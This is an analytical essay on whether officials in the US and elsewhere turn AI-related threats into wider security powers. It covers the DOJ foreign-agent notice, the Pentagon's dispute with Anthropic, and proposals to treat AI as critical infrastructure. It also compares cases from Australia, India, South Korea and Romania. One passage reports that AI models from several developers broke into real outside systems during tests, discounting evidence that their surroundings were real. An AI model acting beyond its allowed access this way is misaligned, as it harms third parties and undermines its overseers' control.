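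Between the first posts and the last, on or about September 16 by Klippenstein's chronology, the Justice Department published a notice on foreign agents. The department warned "citizens and noncitizens" that they could face criminal liability if they further "the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" without notifying the government, and listed public demonstrations among the activities covered. The notice did not mention AI. Klippenstein infers from the timing that the department was targeting AI critics. That is plausible, but the department could have had other protests in mind.

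Two laws are involved. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do certain kinds of political or publicity work in the United States "on behalf of a foreign principal" to register and disclose that work, according to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Section 951 of the federal criminal code sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, according to the text reproduced by TRAC, a project that tracks federal prosecutions.

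Both laws cover only people who act for someone else. Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio joins a march because a new data center has raised her electricity bill. The Chinese government may be pleased, and in a loose sense she has furthered one of its goals, but she is not its agent because nobody in China asked her to march. The phrases quoted from the notice blur this distinction, and a protester who read them without a lawyer might reasonably decide to stay at home.

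Lawyers did not see a change in the law. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats the notice as a reminder of penalties that already existed and observes that criminal enforcement had been fairly quiet. On September 25, the legal site Just Security called the announcement "unusual" when it introduced a podcast by Aaron and Hickey (2026), *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*

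The notice also fits badly with the department's earlier policy. In 2025 the department closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under these laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown. That task force would have been useful to an administration that believed China was steering American public opinion.

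### Charges, registrations and the test for capture

As of late November 2026, the government does not appear to have charged any critic of AI as a foreign agent or made one register. Cotton complained in June that nobody in the Singham network had faced charges under FARA. Gooden's letter cites a Fox News report, published later that month, that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups, but that investigation was not mainly about AI. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, asked about the foreign-influence claims.

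On November 18, prosecutors announced a foreign-agent case against Igor D'iu, a Russian national accused of gathering information on a Silicon Valley technology and defense company, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). The charges include interstate stalking and fraud with identity documents. The 2025 policy left such espionage-like conduct open to prosecution, and the case has no evident connection to criticism of AI.

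| Measure | Specific threat? | New or wider power? | Held by a security body? | Used on people who are not the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia bulletin | In part: attacks, but also protest | No | Yes | Yes, for monitoring |
| NSPM-7 | In part | New priorities, no new crimes | Yes | Not shown for AI critics |
| Foreign-agent notice | No | No | Yes, in part | No known case |

Strictly speaking, this is not yet a case of capture, because officials have mostly applied powers they already had to a new group. That is little reassurance, because the government could act against AI critics without asking an audience to approve anything. Congress passed FARA in 1938, and fusion centers are about two decades old, so there is no legislative debate over a new power in which people could object. The remaining checks are judges, who would see a case only after a prosecution or lawsuit began,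 and reporters who obtain documents.

Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, that Anthropic was working on a system to follow anti-AI activism. Boguslaw (2026) writes in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups want AI designated as critical infrastructure, which could make it easier for companies and federal police to exchange information about critics.

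### People who warn about catastrophic risk

Most of the police material described in public is about anger over data centers, electricity and jobs. The Inquirer's account of the Philadelphia bulletin mentions no group that works on catastrophic AI risk. The closest link is the case of Ziz LaSota, which Gizmodo mentions in its article on the WIRED documents. LaSota led a small group that broke away from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where fear of catastrophic AI is common. Prosecutors have connected people around the group to several killings, whose victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, not AI developers. The case is good evidence that a few people near this community have been dangerous, but very weak evidence about the thousands of others who share the worry.

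Politicians have been more direct than the police. In his letter, Cotton cites a panel on "the existential threat of AI" hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders and objects that two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates". One was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which does military research. In his post about revolutionaries, Trump mentions people who think AI could destroy the world in the same sentence as people who dislike having a data center nearby.

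In this case, officials reject the warning and treat the people who give it as the threat. Safety researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a government will use their warnings to justify more power. In the terms of securitization theory, the researchers' referent object (what they want to protect) is humanity, while the officials' is the nation's lead in AI. More careful wording can do little to resolve that conflict, because Trump was objecting to the claim itself. The researchers may even have contributed to the conflict, since a government that believes AI will be as powerful as they say has a stronger reason to protect its lead from anyone who wants to slow down.

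Contact with Chinese scientists is the hardest problem. Any international agreement on dangerous AI would probably need China, and researchers can't prepare one without talking to people at places like Tsinghua. Cotton is entitled to ask who those people work for. Organizations that hold such meetings can answer by publishing who paid, who chose the speakers and the speakers' institutional ties. That would not satisfy someone who considers the meeting itself disloyal, but it would make an open exchange harder to present as covert.

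## Case history: dangerous AI and US security agencies

Cotton and Trump treated people who warn about AI as the problem. In 2026, other American officials considered who should have authority over AI if the technology itself is a security risk. The Pentagon blacklisted a developer that wanted to limit military use of its models. Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of an AI task force, and a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation asked him to give AI the same official status as dams and hospitals. Of these three actions, only the blacklisting used a legal power against anyone.

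### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public in February 2026, its model Claude was the only AI system in certain classified military environments, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and allow "any lawful use", according to Just Security. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products someone might use to sabotage or manipulate government systems, and Anthropic sued.

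Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought the surveillance limit was unnecessary because the law and the department's own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. He told an interviewer that the Pentagon was "not the FBI" and that it was "crazy" to suggest it wanted to spy on the public, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Most of the Defense Department has nothing to do with domestic surveillance, but it includes the National Security Agency, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years after September 11.

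Michael's assurance also depends on what "mass surveillance" means. Just Security objected that the Pentagon and the companies that accepted its position had left this open, particularly for communications metadata and other information that is for sale. Data brokers can sell agencies some records that would otherwise require a warrant. The labor of reading such records used to protect most people. EPIC, a privacy group, warned in April that AI would remove this protection by letting the government infer religion, politics or medical history from billions of data points. This use of purchased data could be lawful and still be what Anthropic was trying to prevent.

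OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown with Anthropic, and says the deal bans mass domestic surveillance. In a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), someone at the company called harm to democracy one of the most important risks of AI and wished the deal had gone ahead in different circumstances.

### A developer's influence as a threat

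In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The concern is reasonable, because a developer trains the model, issues the updates and decides which requests the model refuses. If the developer objected to a military operation, it could in principle change the model or withdraw it at a bad moment.

A writer for Lawfare, a national-security law site, has compared AI models to human insiders like Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. The writer argues that organizations give models tasks, access and discretion, as they do human insiders. On this view, anyone who can retrain a model has influence over an insider. A subtle change would also be hard to catch, since a model can give different answers to similar questions even when nothing is wrong with it.

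Every developer has this influence, including OpenAI. Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon which uses it objected to. A company that planned to sabotage a military system would probably not reveal its objections by asking for a contract clause. The Pentagon could also have reduced the risk without blacklisting anyone, for example by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, testing each update before installing it, and keeping a second supplier ready. These measures take time, though, and it may not have had a second supplier ready in February.

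The department was also less worried about how models might behave. In a January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered it to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) quotes the memorandum and cites a March 4 Washington Post report that described Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran. The military was therefore relying heavily on Claude during the dispute. This makes it harder to believe that officials thought the model was compromised, although heavy reliance also makes a supplier's influence matter more.

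### Two courts, two answers

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled the other way by two votes to one, upholding a parallel supply chain risk designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both decisions. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

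Whether this is capture depends on whether Anthropic posed the danger that supply-chain law exists to prevent. The California court's finding of retaliation concerns the Pentagon's motive, which the four-part test does not cover. But the only publicly visible difference between Anthropic and its competitors is a disagreement about policy. That puts the case closer to capture than the appeals ruling implies, though judges may have seen classified evidence to the contrary.

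The Pentagon can now exclude an American developer on the ground that the developer has influence over its own product. Anthropic's limits addressed a feared but only possible use of AI, surveillance of the whole population, and the dispute is not evidence that the Pentagon has done this. A more immediate danger is that other developers will stop asking for limits because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic seems to want the business back. In an earlier article on the company's monitoring of opponents, Boguslaw noted that it was hiring for "national security sales".

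### The summer's break-ins

While the lawsuits went on, AI models broke into real computer systems. OpenAI models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

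Of the threats in these case histories, this one comes closest to AI beyond human control. The break-ins happened, the developers admitted them, and no foreign enemy or dissident was involved.

After the Hugging Face hack, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill fits the danger better than the Pakistani and Argentine laws do, because the order would apply to a system and not to people who post about it. There is also a good argument for acting quickly, since a model that is breaking into other companies' computers may do a lot of damage before a court can meet. But a shutdown order could take a lawful service away from millions of users, and DHS might be unwilling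 to publish its evidence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, three weeks after his posts about a conspiracy against AI, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The week before, Trump had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, which amounted to self-policing, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

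The mandate is mostly about keeping America ahead in AI, which Trump prefers to call "Super Intelligence". He wrote that the group would coordinate federal efforts toward that goal and protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027, it must also write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

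Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Emil Michael, who had argued that Anthropic's surveillance limit was unnecessary. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Accounts differ on the role of Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ruberry describes him as heading the task force with Clayton, but the Associated Press story in Fortune lists him among the other members. The difference matters because shared leadership would put a regulator in charge alongside an intelligence official. The FTC, a civilian agency, can sue companies for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers, while the director of national intelligence coordinates the spy agencies and has no general authority over private companies.

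*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by October 19 the task force was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton was getting mostly positive reviews in Washington. That approach would leave much of the work to agencies such as the FTC. It also suits Clayton's background as a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term. Trump may have chosen him more for that background than for his position as national intelligence chief.

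So far, the intelligence director has gained influence but no new legal power. People who fear that spy agencies will end up supervising civilian AI have reason to read the February report closely, especially for any recommendation of lasting powers, because a less sensible successor to Clayton could inherit them.

### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the nonprofit that quoted Hegseth's memorandum, asked Trump to designate AI as critical infrastructure. American law uses that term for systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The government recognizes 16 such sectors. Companies in these sectors can get security software, real-time threat intelligence and help with cyberattacks, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate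 AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

The ARI report, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, argues that because a few companies build the models everyone else relies on, an attacker who corrupts one model could harm hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. Attackers might also poison training data, steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or destroy one of a data center's large power transformers, which can take months or years to replace. The danger to the buildings is real, since Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

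The Biden administration refused similar requests in 2024, when it declined to create sectors for space systems and for the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Kelly and Maksimov reply that no existing regulator can handle AI's risks and that some of AI's weaknesses, such as poisoned training data, have no parallel elsewhere.

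Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, information would move in several directions:

| From | To | What |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Government | Reports of cyber incidents, under a 2022 law |
| Intelligence agencies | AI companies | Estimates of the risks to the sector |
| Data centers | A federal task force | Audits of physical, cyber and personnel security |

A lead agency would coordinate all this and work with companies on security standards. Maksimov told CyberScoop that the best choice was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already manages eight sectors. CISA is a civilian agency whose staff do not make arrests, but it is part of DHS, whose analysts have written about "anti-technology extremists".

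### Would it widen surveillance of critics?

Three months later, Boguslaw, citing unnamed sources, reported in The American Prospect that the designation "would serve largely to step up surveillance activities on individual critics of AI models".

The text of ARI's report does not support the word "largely". Kelly and Maksimov write mainly about foreign states and technical flaws, never mention protesters, and do not ask for any new power to search, wiretap or arrest. Incident reports under the 2022 law concern cyberattacks, so they would not cover a march outside a data center.

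A weaker version of Boguslaw's claim is plausible. Companies that receive government intelligence about threats to their buildings will want to know about local threats as well as Iranian ones. Police already scan social media for posts against data centers, as Sledge and Biddle showed. If analysts passed that material through the new channels, a company could learn which of its neighbors had organized a petition. ARI's only limit on sharing intelligence estimates is that it happen "as permitted by law and regulation". ARI does not define "threat" or rule out sharing names.

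ARI does not appear to have responded publicly to Boguslaw's article. It had already given its reasons for seeking the designation in an August press release, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* (Justice, 2026), in which Maksimov argued that "the private sector alone cannot protect AI systems from sector-wide adversarial attacks". This is a good reason for a designation, but it does not address what would stop the sharing of information about critics.

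Critics of data centers may have more to fear from the proposal's industrial powers than from surveillance. ARI wants the lead agency to be able to coordinate emergency industrial powers and speed up construction, for example through "streamlined permitting". The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) likewise combines better security with fewer barriers to expansion. Residents can object to a data center at permit hearings, and an official could shorten those hearings in the name of national security.

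The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory fits this case fairly well. ARI resembles the Baptists, with a sincere and mostly sound argument about safety, while companies that want faster permits would profit from the same designation. ARI begins with the danger a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos could pose to hospitals and utilities, but much of what it recommends protects the companies that build such models.

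### Whether the designation will happen

Trump had not created an AI sector by the time Boguslaw's article appeared in late November, and the process for creating one was not working well. The government was reviewing the 2024 memorandum that defines the sectors. CISA told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that it could not start new risk assessments until the review ended, and as of July it expected to finish them by March 31, 2027. CISA's acting director has also said that the agency is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific assets that adversaries are most likely to attack, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

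Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted a turf war over who would lead an AI sector, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI policy. But he also told CyberScoop that a new sector may not be needed. CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a program DHS introduced in July. OpenAI or Anthropic could receive much of what ARI wants for them this way, with far less public debate than a presidential memorandum would attract.

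Researchers at the Mercatus Center, who generally favor light regulation, had earlier objected that current policy lets almost anything count as critical infrastructure and that the framework is unfit for regulating AI. The vagueness they objected to is also a reason to worry about capture, because it makes capture hard to prove.

### What security agencies can offer

Security agencies should still be involved, because they know things that AI companies cannot find out for themselves, such as which foreign hackers are inside a power grid and what they are looking for. CISA also has long experience of attacks that spread from one industry to another. Without a designation, according to the American Security Project, no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on a data center, and it would be better to settle that question before an attack. *Load-Bearing*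 (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) also warns that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

These advantages mostly concern attacks from outside. When a developer's own model misbehaves, the people who understand it best are at the developer, or perhaps at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department. ARI wants the center to help set security standards. Intelligence officers can share what they know with such a body without running it. The Pentagon has a further problem as a judge of safety, because it is an eager customer and its secretary has written that he would accept imperfect alignment to get AI sooner.

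| Measure | Power gained by late 2026 | Power feared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic designation | Pentagon may exclude a developer, under one of two laws | Mass surveillance with AI; developers who no longer dare to set limits |
| DHS shutdown bill | None from its introduction | Shutdowns on secret or weak evidence |
| Super Intelligence Force | Influence for the intelligence director | Spy agencies supervising civilian AI |
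| Critical infrastructure proposal | None | Files on critics shared with companies; fewer chances to object to data centers |

Of these case histories, ARI's proposal comes closest to testing whether advocates of AI safety measures unintentionally help expand security powers, and the result is mixed. No agency has gained anything from the proposal yet, and most of what ARI asked for fits the danger it described. But ARI left "threat" undefined in a year when police were already applying the word to protesters. One sentence excluding lawful speech and assembly from the information that agencies and companies may exchange would have answered much of Boguslaw's objection without weakening protection against Iran.

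## Comparison cases: powers that were blocked, reversed or disputed

In Pakistan, Indonesia and Argentina, officials named a threat and security bodies gained wider powers. These cases alone can't show why the powers grew, because officials elsewhere may have made similar claims without gaining new powers. By contrast, Australian senators blocked a bill, an Indian court struck down a rule, and South Korean lawmakers ended martial law within hours. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after the president declassified intelligence notes, and Romanians are still arguing about that decision two years later.

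### Australia: a bill without a Senate majority

In 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed new powers for the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the civilian media regulator. The regulator could have monitored digital platforms and required them to keep records about misinformation and disinformation, according to ABC News' *Australia withdraws a misinformation bill after critics compare it to censorship*. The bill targeted false content that could contribute to "serious harm", which included harm to public health or the operation of government, vilification of a group, and physical injury. Platforms that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to 5 percent of their global revenue, The Daily Aus' *Federal Government decides to abandon misinformation bill* reported. Only companies would have been fined, not the people who posted, but a company facing a fine that large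 might well delete lawful posts to be safe.

This was the government's second attempt, a rewrite of an earlier draft that drew heavy criticism in 2023, according to Information Age. The new version passed the House of Representatives by 78 votes to 57 on November 7, according to Christian Daily International's *Australian government withdraws controversial misinformation bill*, and then went to a Senate committee. Labor had no majority in the Senate, so it needed support from either the conservative Coalition or the Greens and some independents.

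The Coalition called Australia's misinformation and disinformation bill censorship, the Greens wanted it withdrawn, and the Australian Christian Lobby called it "Orwellian". On November 24 the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned it, saying there was no pathway through the Senate. *Misinformation and disinformation laws shelved* (Pollock, 2024) quotes her statement, which invited all members of parliament to work on other proposals.

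Rowland complained that the Coalition had promised similar safeguards when it was in government. If so, party rivalry probably did as much as principle to defeat the bill, and a different election result might have produced a similar law. Parliament was still willing to regulate the internet, and within days it banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, with the Coalition's support.

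Rowland also said that 80 percent of Australians wanted action on disinformation. If that figure is accurate, public worry was not enough to pass the bill, because the senators whose votes were needed were unconvinced. However, the bill could not have met the definition of capture even if it had passed, because the media regulator is not a security body.

### India: who decides what is false about the government

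In 2018, mobs in India killed about two dozen people after false rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. But when the government amended its internet rules in 2023 to create a fact-check unit, it limited the unit to information about the central government's business. That remit would usually have excluded rumors about kidnappers, but could have included a joke about the prime minister's spending.

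The unit could declare a post about the government fake, false or misleading. The platform then had to remove the post or be ready to defend its decision in court, according to The Free Press Journal. Indian law normally shields platforms from liability for what their users write, and few companies would risk a lawsuit over a single user's post. The unit could therefore have led platforms to remove many posts without ordering them to.

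The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and other press bodies challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, as Lokmat Times' *Bombay High Court Formally Strikes Down Centre’s Fact Check Unit* reports. In January 2024, Justice Gautam Patel voted to strike the rule down and Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold it, so the court appointed a third judge, Atul Chandurkar.

On March 20, a month before a general election began, the government issued a notice naming the Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit as the official one, without waiting for Chandurkar's decision (quoted in Supreme Court of India, 2024). The Supreme Court suspended the notice the next day.

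On September 20 Chandurkar sided with Patel. He found the rule so vague and broad that it could chill the speech of platforms as well as individuals, according to Rediff's *'Unconstitutional': HC formally strikes down govt's fact checking unit* (2024). He also found that it violated the constitutional rights to equality and free speech and failed the test of proportionality, as Newslaundry's *Bombay High Court strikes down IT Rules amendment* (2024) reported. The rule also went beyond the law it was supposed to implement, because a ministry had used it to create a restriction that parliament had not authorized. SFLC.in (2024), a digital-rights group, pointed out that under the rule a news item could be legal in print and illegal online.

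Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* emphasizes that the government would have been the final judge of "fake news" about itself. A court can object to that arrangement even if it fully accepts that false news is a threat.

The government has since gained faster ways to remove content. The home ministry, which oversees India's internal security, runs a portal called Sahyog through its cybercrime center. Central agencies and state police use it to send removal notices directly to platforms. The social media company X challenged the portal in the High Court of another state, Karnataka, and lost in September 2025. In February 2026 the information technology ministry amended its rules to require labels on realistic AI-made content and to cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three.

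A short deadline makes some sense for deepfakes, which can do most of their damage within hours. But the three-hour limit also covers unlawful content that has nothing to do with AI, and it leaves platforms little time to ask a lawyer whether a notice is valid. The portal belongs to a security body, whereas the fact-check unit would have belonged to the information ministry, so India is now closer to capture than when the court struck down the rule. Whether it meets the definition depends on how many notices concern critics and how many concern fraud, threats or sexual images.

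### South Korea: election hacking and martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. His decree banned all political activity, and he sent troops to parliament and to the National Election Commission. Police helped the military seize two of the commission's offices, according to Newsday (2025).

Nine days later, in a televised address, Yoon named election security as one of his main reasons for declaring martial law. The Korea Times (2024) reported that he had been shocked by a 2023 audit in which the National Intelligence Service found the election commission's network vulnerable to hacking. He also said that North Korea had attacked the commission and that the commission had at first refused an inspection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon*. He had therefore told the defense minister to inspect its computers.

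The audit found real flaws, but the election commission said it had given the auditors system diagrams and test accounts and left some intrusion defenses off, as The Asia Business Daily's *Central Election Commission* reported. Testers often work this way because it lets them find more flaws in less time, but it means the audit showed what an intruder might do with a lot of inside help. The commission also said that it had found no trace of a North Korean breach and that most of the flaws had been fixed. South Koreans vote on paper, so officials can recount the ballots if they suspect someone has altered a database.

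The intelligence service would not support the president's inference. On December 19 it repeated that it could not judge from the audit whether anyone had committed election fraud. It said intrusion and manipulation were possible but that it had not confirmed either, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Conflicting Claims by President Yoon... NIS States "Cannot Judge Election Fraud*. Baek Jong-wook, a former NIS official, later told the Constitutional Court that the audit had covered only computer security, as Park reported for a news agency.

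The military's targets extended far beyond people who could have hacked an election. An arrest list included the speaker of parliament, the leaders of both main parties, journalists, election commissioners and judges, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law. Nobody on the list was detained. In his final defense, Yoon accused the opposition of acting under North Korean influence, and NK News counted 48 references to the Democratic Party in his 77-page statement.

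Yoon declared martial law first and explained the hacking threat to the public only when he had to defend himself, the reverse of the order that securitization theory predicts. A special counsel later concluded that he had been preparing since at least October 2023 and wanted to eliminate opponents and hold on to power, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. The NIS had announced its audit results that same month, so the dates alone don't rule out that the audit alarmed him.

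South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of lawmakers demands it. The opposition held a majority, and 190 lawmakers got past the police and soldiers and voted unanimously to end President Yoon's martial law, which lasted about six hours. Parliament impeached Yoon on December 14 with 204 of its 300 votes, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on April 4, 2025 (Won, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, 2025). The court's grounds included the unlawful search of the election commission, according to KoreanTopik's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025). In February 2026, a district court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection (Verfassungsblog, *The Price of Constitutional Subversion*, 2026).

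The courts punished Yoon, but they would have been too slow to protect parliament that night.

### Romania: an election annulled in two days

Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist little known weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024. The country's defense council saw intelligence about the campaign a few days later but did not publish it. On December 2 the Constitutional Court confirmed the result.

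President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence on December 4. It described manipulation of TikTok in Georgescu's favor, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The court annulled the whole election on December 6, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff.

The notes came from two intelligence services, an interior ministry directorate and the state's telecommunications service (Dobrescu, 2025, *Annulment of the electoral process*). The court found that hidden uses of digital technology and AI had distorted the campaign. It also found that promotional material for one candidate lacked the required labels, that social media algorithms had favored him, and that he had declared a campaign budget of zero. The ruling did not explain what the AI had done, and paid influencers, unlabeled videos and coordinated accounts can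 work without AI.

#### A defense against interference

PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, presents the case as proof that Russia can and will interfere in Western elections. Simina Tănăsescu, who later became head of the court, defended the ruling without relying on Russian interference. She said that a candidate's spectacular rise in popularity with no declared spending had to be examined, and that the court could not have established the violation earlier, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*.

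The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gave this view some support in its general guidance. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) states that foreign influence can do as much damage as a candidate's own violations. It also states that requiring proof of a changed result would set the bar too high, and that genuine and objective doubts about the result could be enough.

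#### Too much weight on the agencies' word

Other parts of the Commission's guidance raise problems for the court's ruling. The Commission says that a court annulling an election on its own initiative must show its evidence, let the candidates respond, and not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also says that success on social media does not by itself show that a candidate broke the rules. The Commission declined to judge the Romanian ruling, but APADOR-CH did so in *the 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*.

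The notes were no longer classified when the court used them, so the ruling may comply with the letter of the guidance. However, publishing an agency's conclusions does not necessarily make its evidence public. Gabriel Elefteriu, an analyst quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), said the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference or of credible links between Georgescu and Russia. In December 2024, the investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced funding for one pro-Georgescu TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government.

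A court, not the intelligence agencies, held the power to annul the election, so this is not capture by the four-part test. But the agencies supplied most of the facts, and the president chose when to release them. If he had released them when the defense council saw them, Georgescu would have had about a week to answer, and the court could have asked for the underlying records before it confirmed the result.

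#### What later inquiries have found

No published inquiry has settled the dispute. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to stir up violence after the annulment. He denies the charge. Even if it is true, it can't show that the ruling was justified, because the alleged plot came after the ruling. Prosecutors also opened a case about the annulment itself in July 2026, after 600 complaints (Marin 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

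In November 2026 the opposition party AUR published its own report of more than 430 pages. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) describes the presidency's reply, which said that the court's evidence had been "incomplete at the time of the ruling" because there was too little time to verify it, but that later checks had confirmed it. The presidency listed three grounds for the annulment: hidden online promotion, unlabeled advertising and undeclared spending. It mentioned algorithms but not AI, and it did not list Russian interference as a ground. It also argued that the effect on the vote was obvious because Georgescu had polled at 3 percent two weeks before winning 23 percent. A jump that size is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that effect, because polls miss late surges and voters may have liked him.

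Three days later President Nicușor Dan said the court had annulled the vote over undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). He then clarified that this did not rule out Russian attempts at manipulation. On December 3 he said his long-promised report would describe Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Dan, who won the 2025 rerun, has an interest in how the annulment is explained, as does AUR, whose leader, George Simion, lost to him.

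Georgescu's campaign probably broke the spending rules, and Russia may well have helped him. But Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election before anyone could check how much either had affected the vote.

### What made the difference

| Country | Threat named | Power sought or used | Who held or would have held it | What stopped or allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Harmful falsehoods online | Oversight and fines for platforms | Media regulator | No Senate majority |
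| India | Falsehoods about the government | Labeling posts as false | Information ministry's unit | High Court, after a Supreme Court suspension |
| South Korea | Hacked elections, North Korean influence | Martial law | Army | Parliament, then the courts |
| Romania | Covert online campaigning, foreign interference | Annulling an election | Constitutional Court | Declassified notes and a court ruling |

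Independent courts did not always limit state power. The Bombay court refused to let a government judge claims about itself, but the Romanian court used a broadly worded power to cancel a vote it had just confirmed.

Legislatures mattered most where the government lacked a majority. It also mattered what happened if they did nothing. An Australian bill fails without a Senate vote, whereas an Argentine emergency decree stays in force unless Congress acts. South Korean lawmakers also had to act, but they needed only a simple majority and reached it overnight. In India the ministry wrote the rule itself, so the legislature had little part in it.

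Press organizations helped most directly in India, where they brought the case. In Romania, journalists found information that was not in the declassified notes.

South Korea and Romania suggest that public disclosure works only if people have time to use it. South Korea's election commission and intelligence service had more than a year to discuss the audit before Yoon relied on it in public, and they could explain what it did not show. Romanians had two days to read the agencies' notes before the court ruled. Officials in both countries disclosed part of the evidence, but the agency that produced it publicly contradicted the president's use of it only in South Korea.

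Timing also affected how much a check could undo. India's Supreme Court acted before the fact-check unit could use its new power. Romania held another election, but it could not recreate the first one.

### How much four cases can prove

These cases disprove the simplest version of the theory, that naming a serious threat is enough to gain a power. They also make it more plausible that divided legislatures and courts that act early can block a power, but they can't show how often that happens. The four countries differ in wealth, party systems, constitutions and much else, and four outcomes are too few to separate the effects of those differences. The same facts could also support a fairly convincing argument that a free press explains the outcomes.

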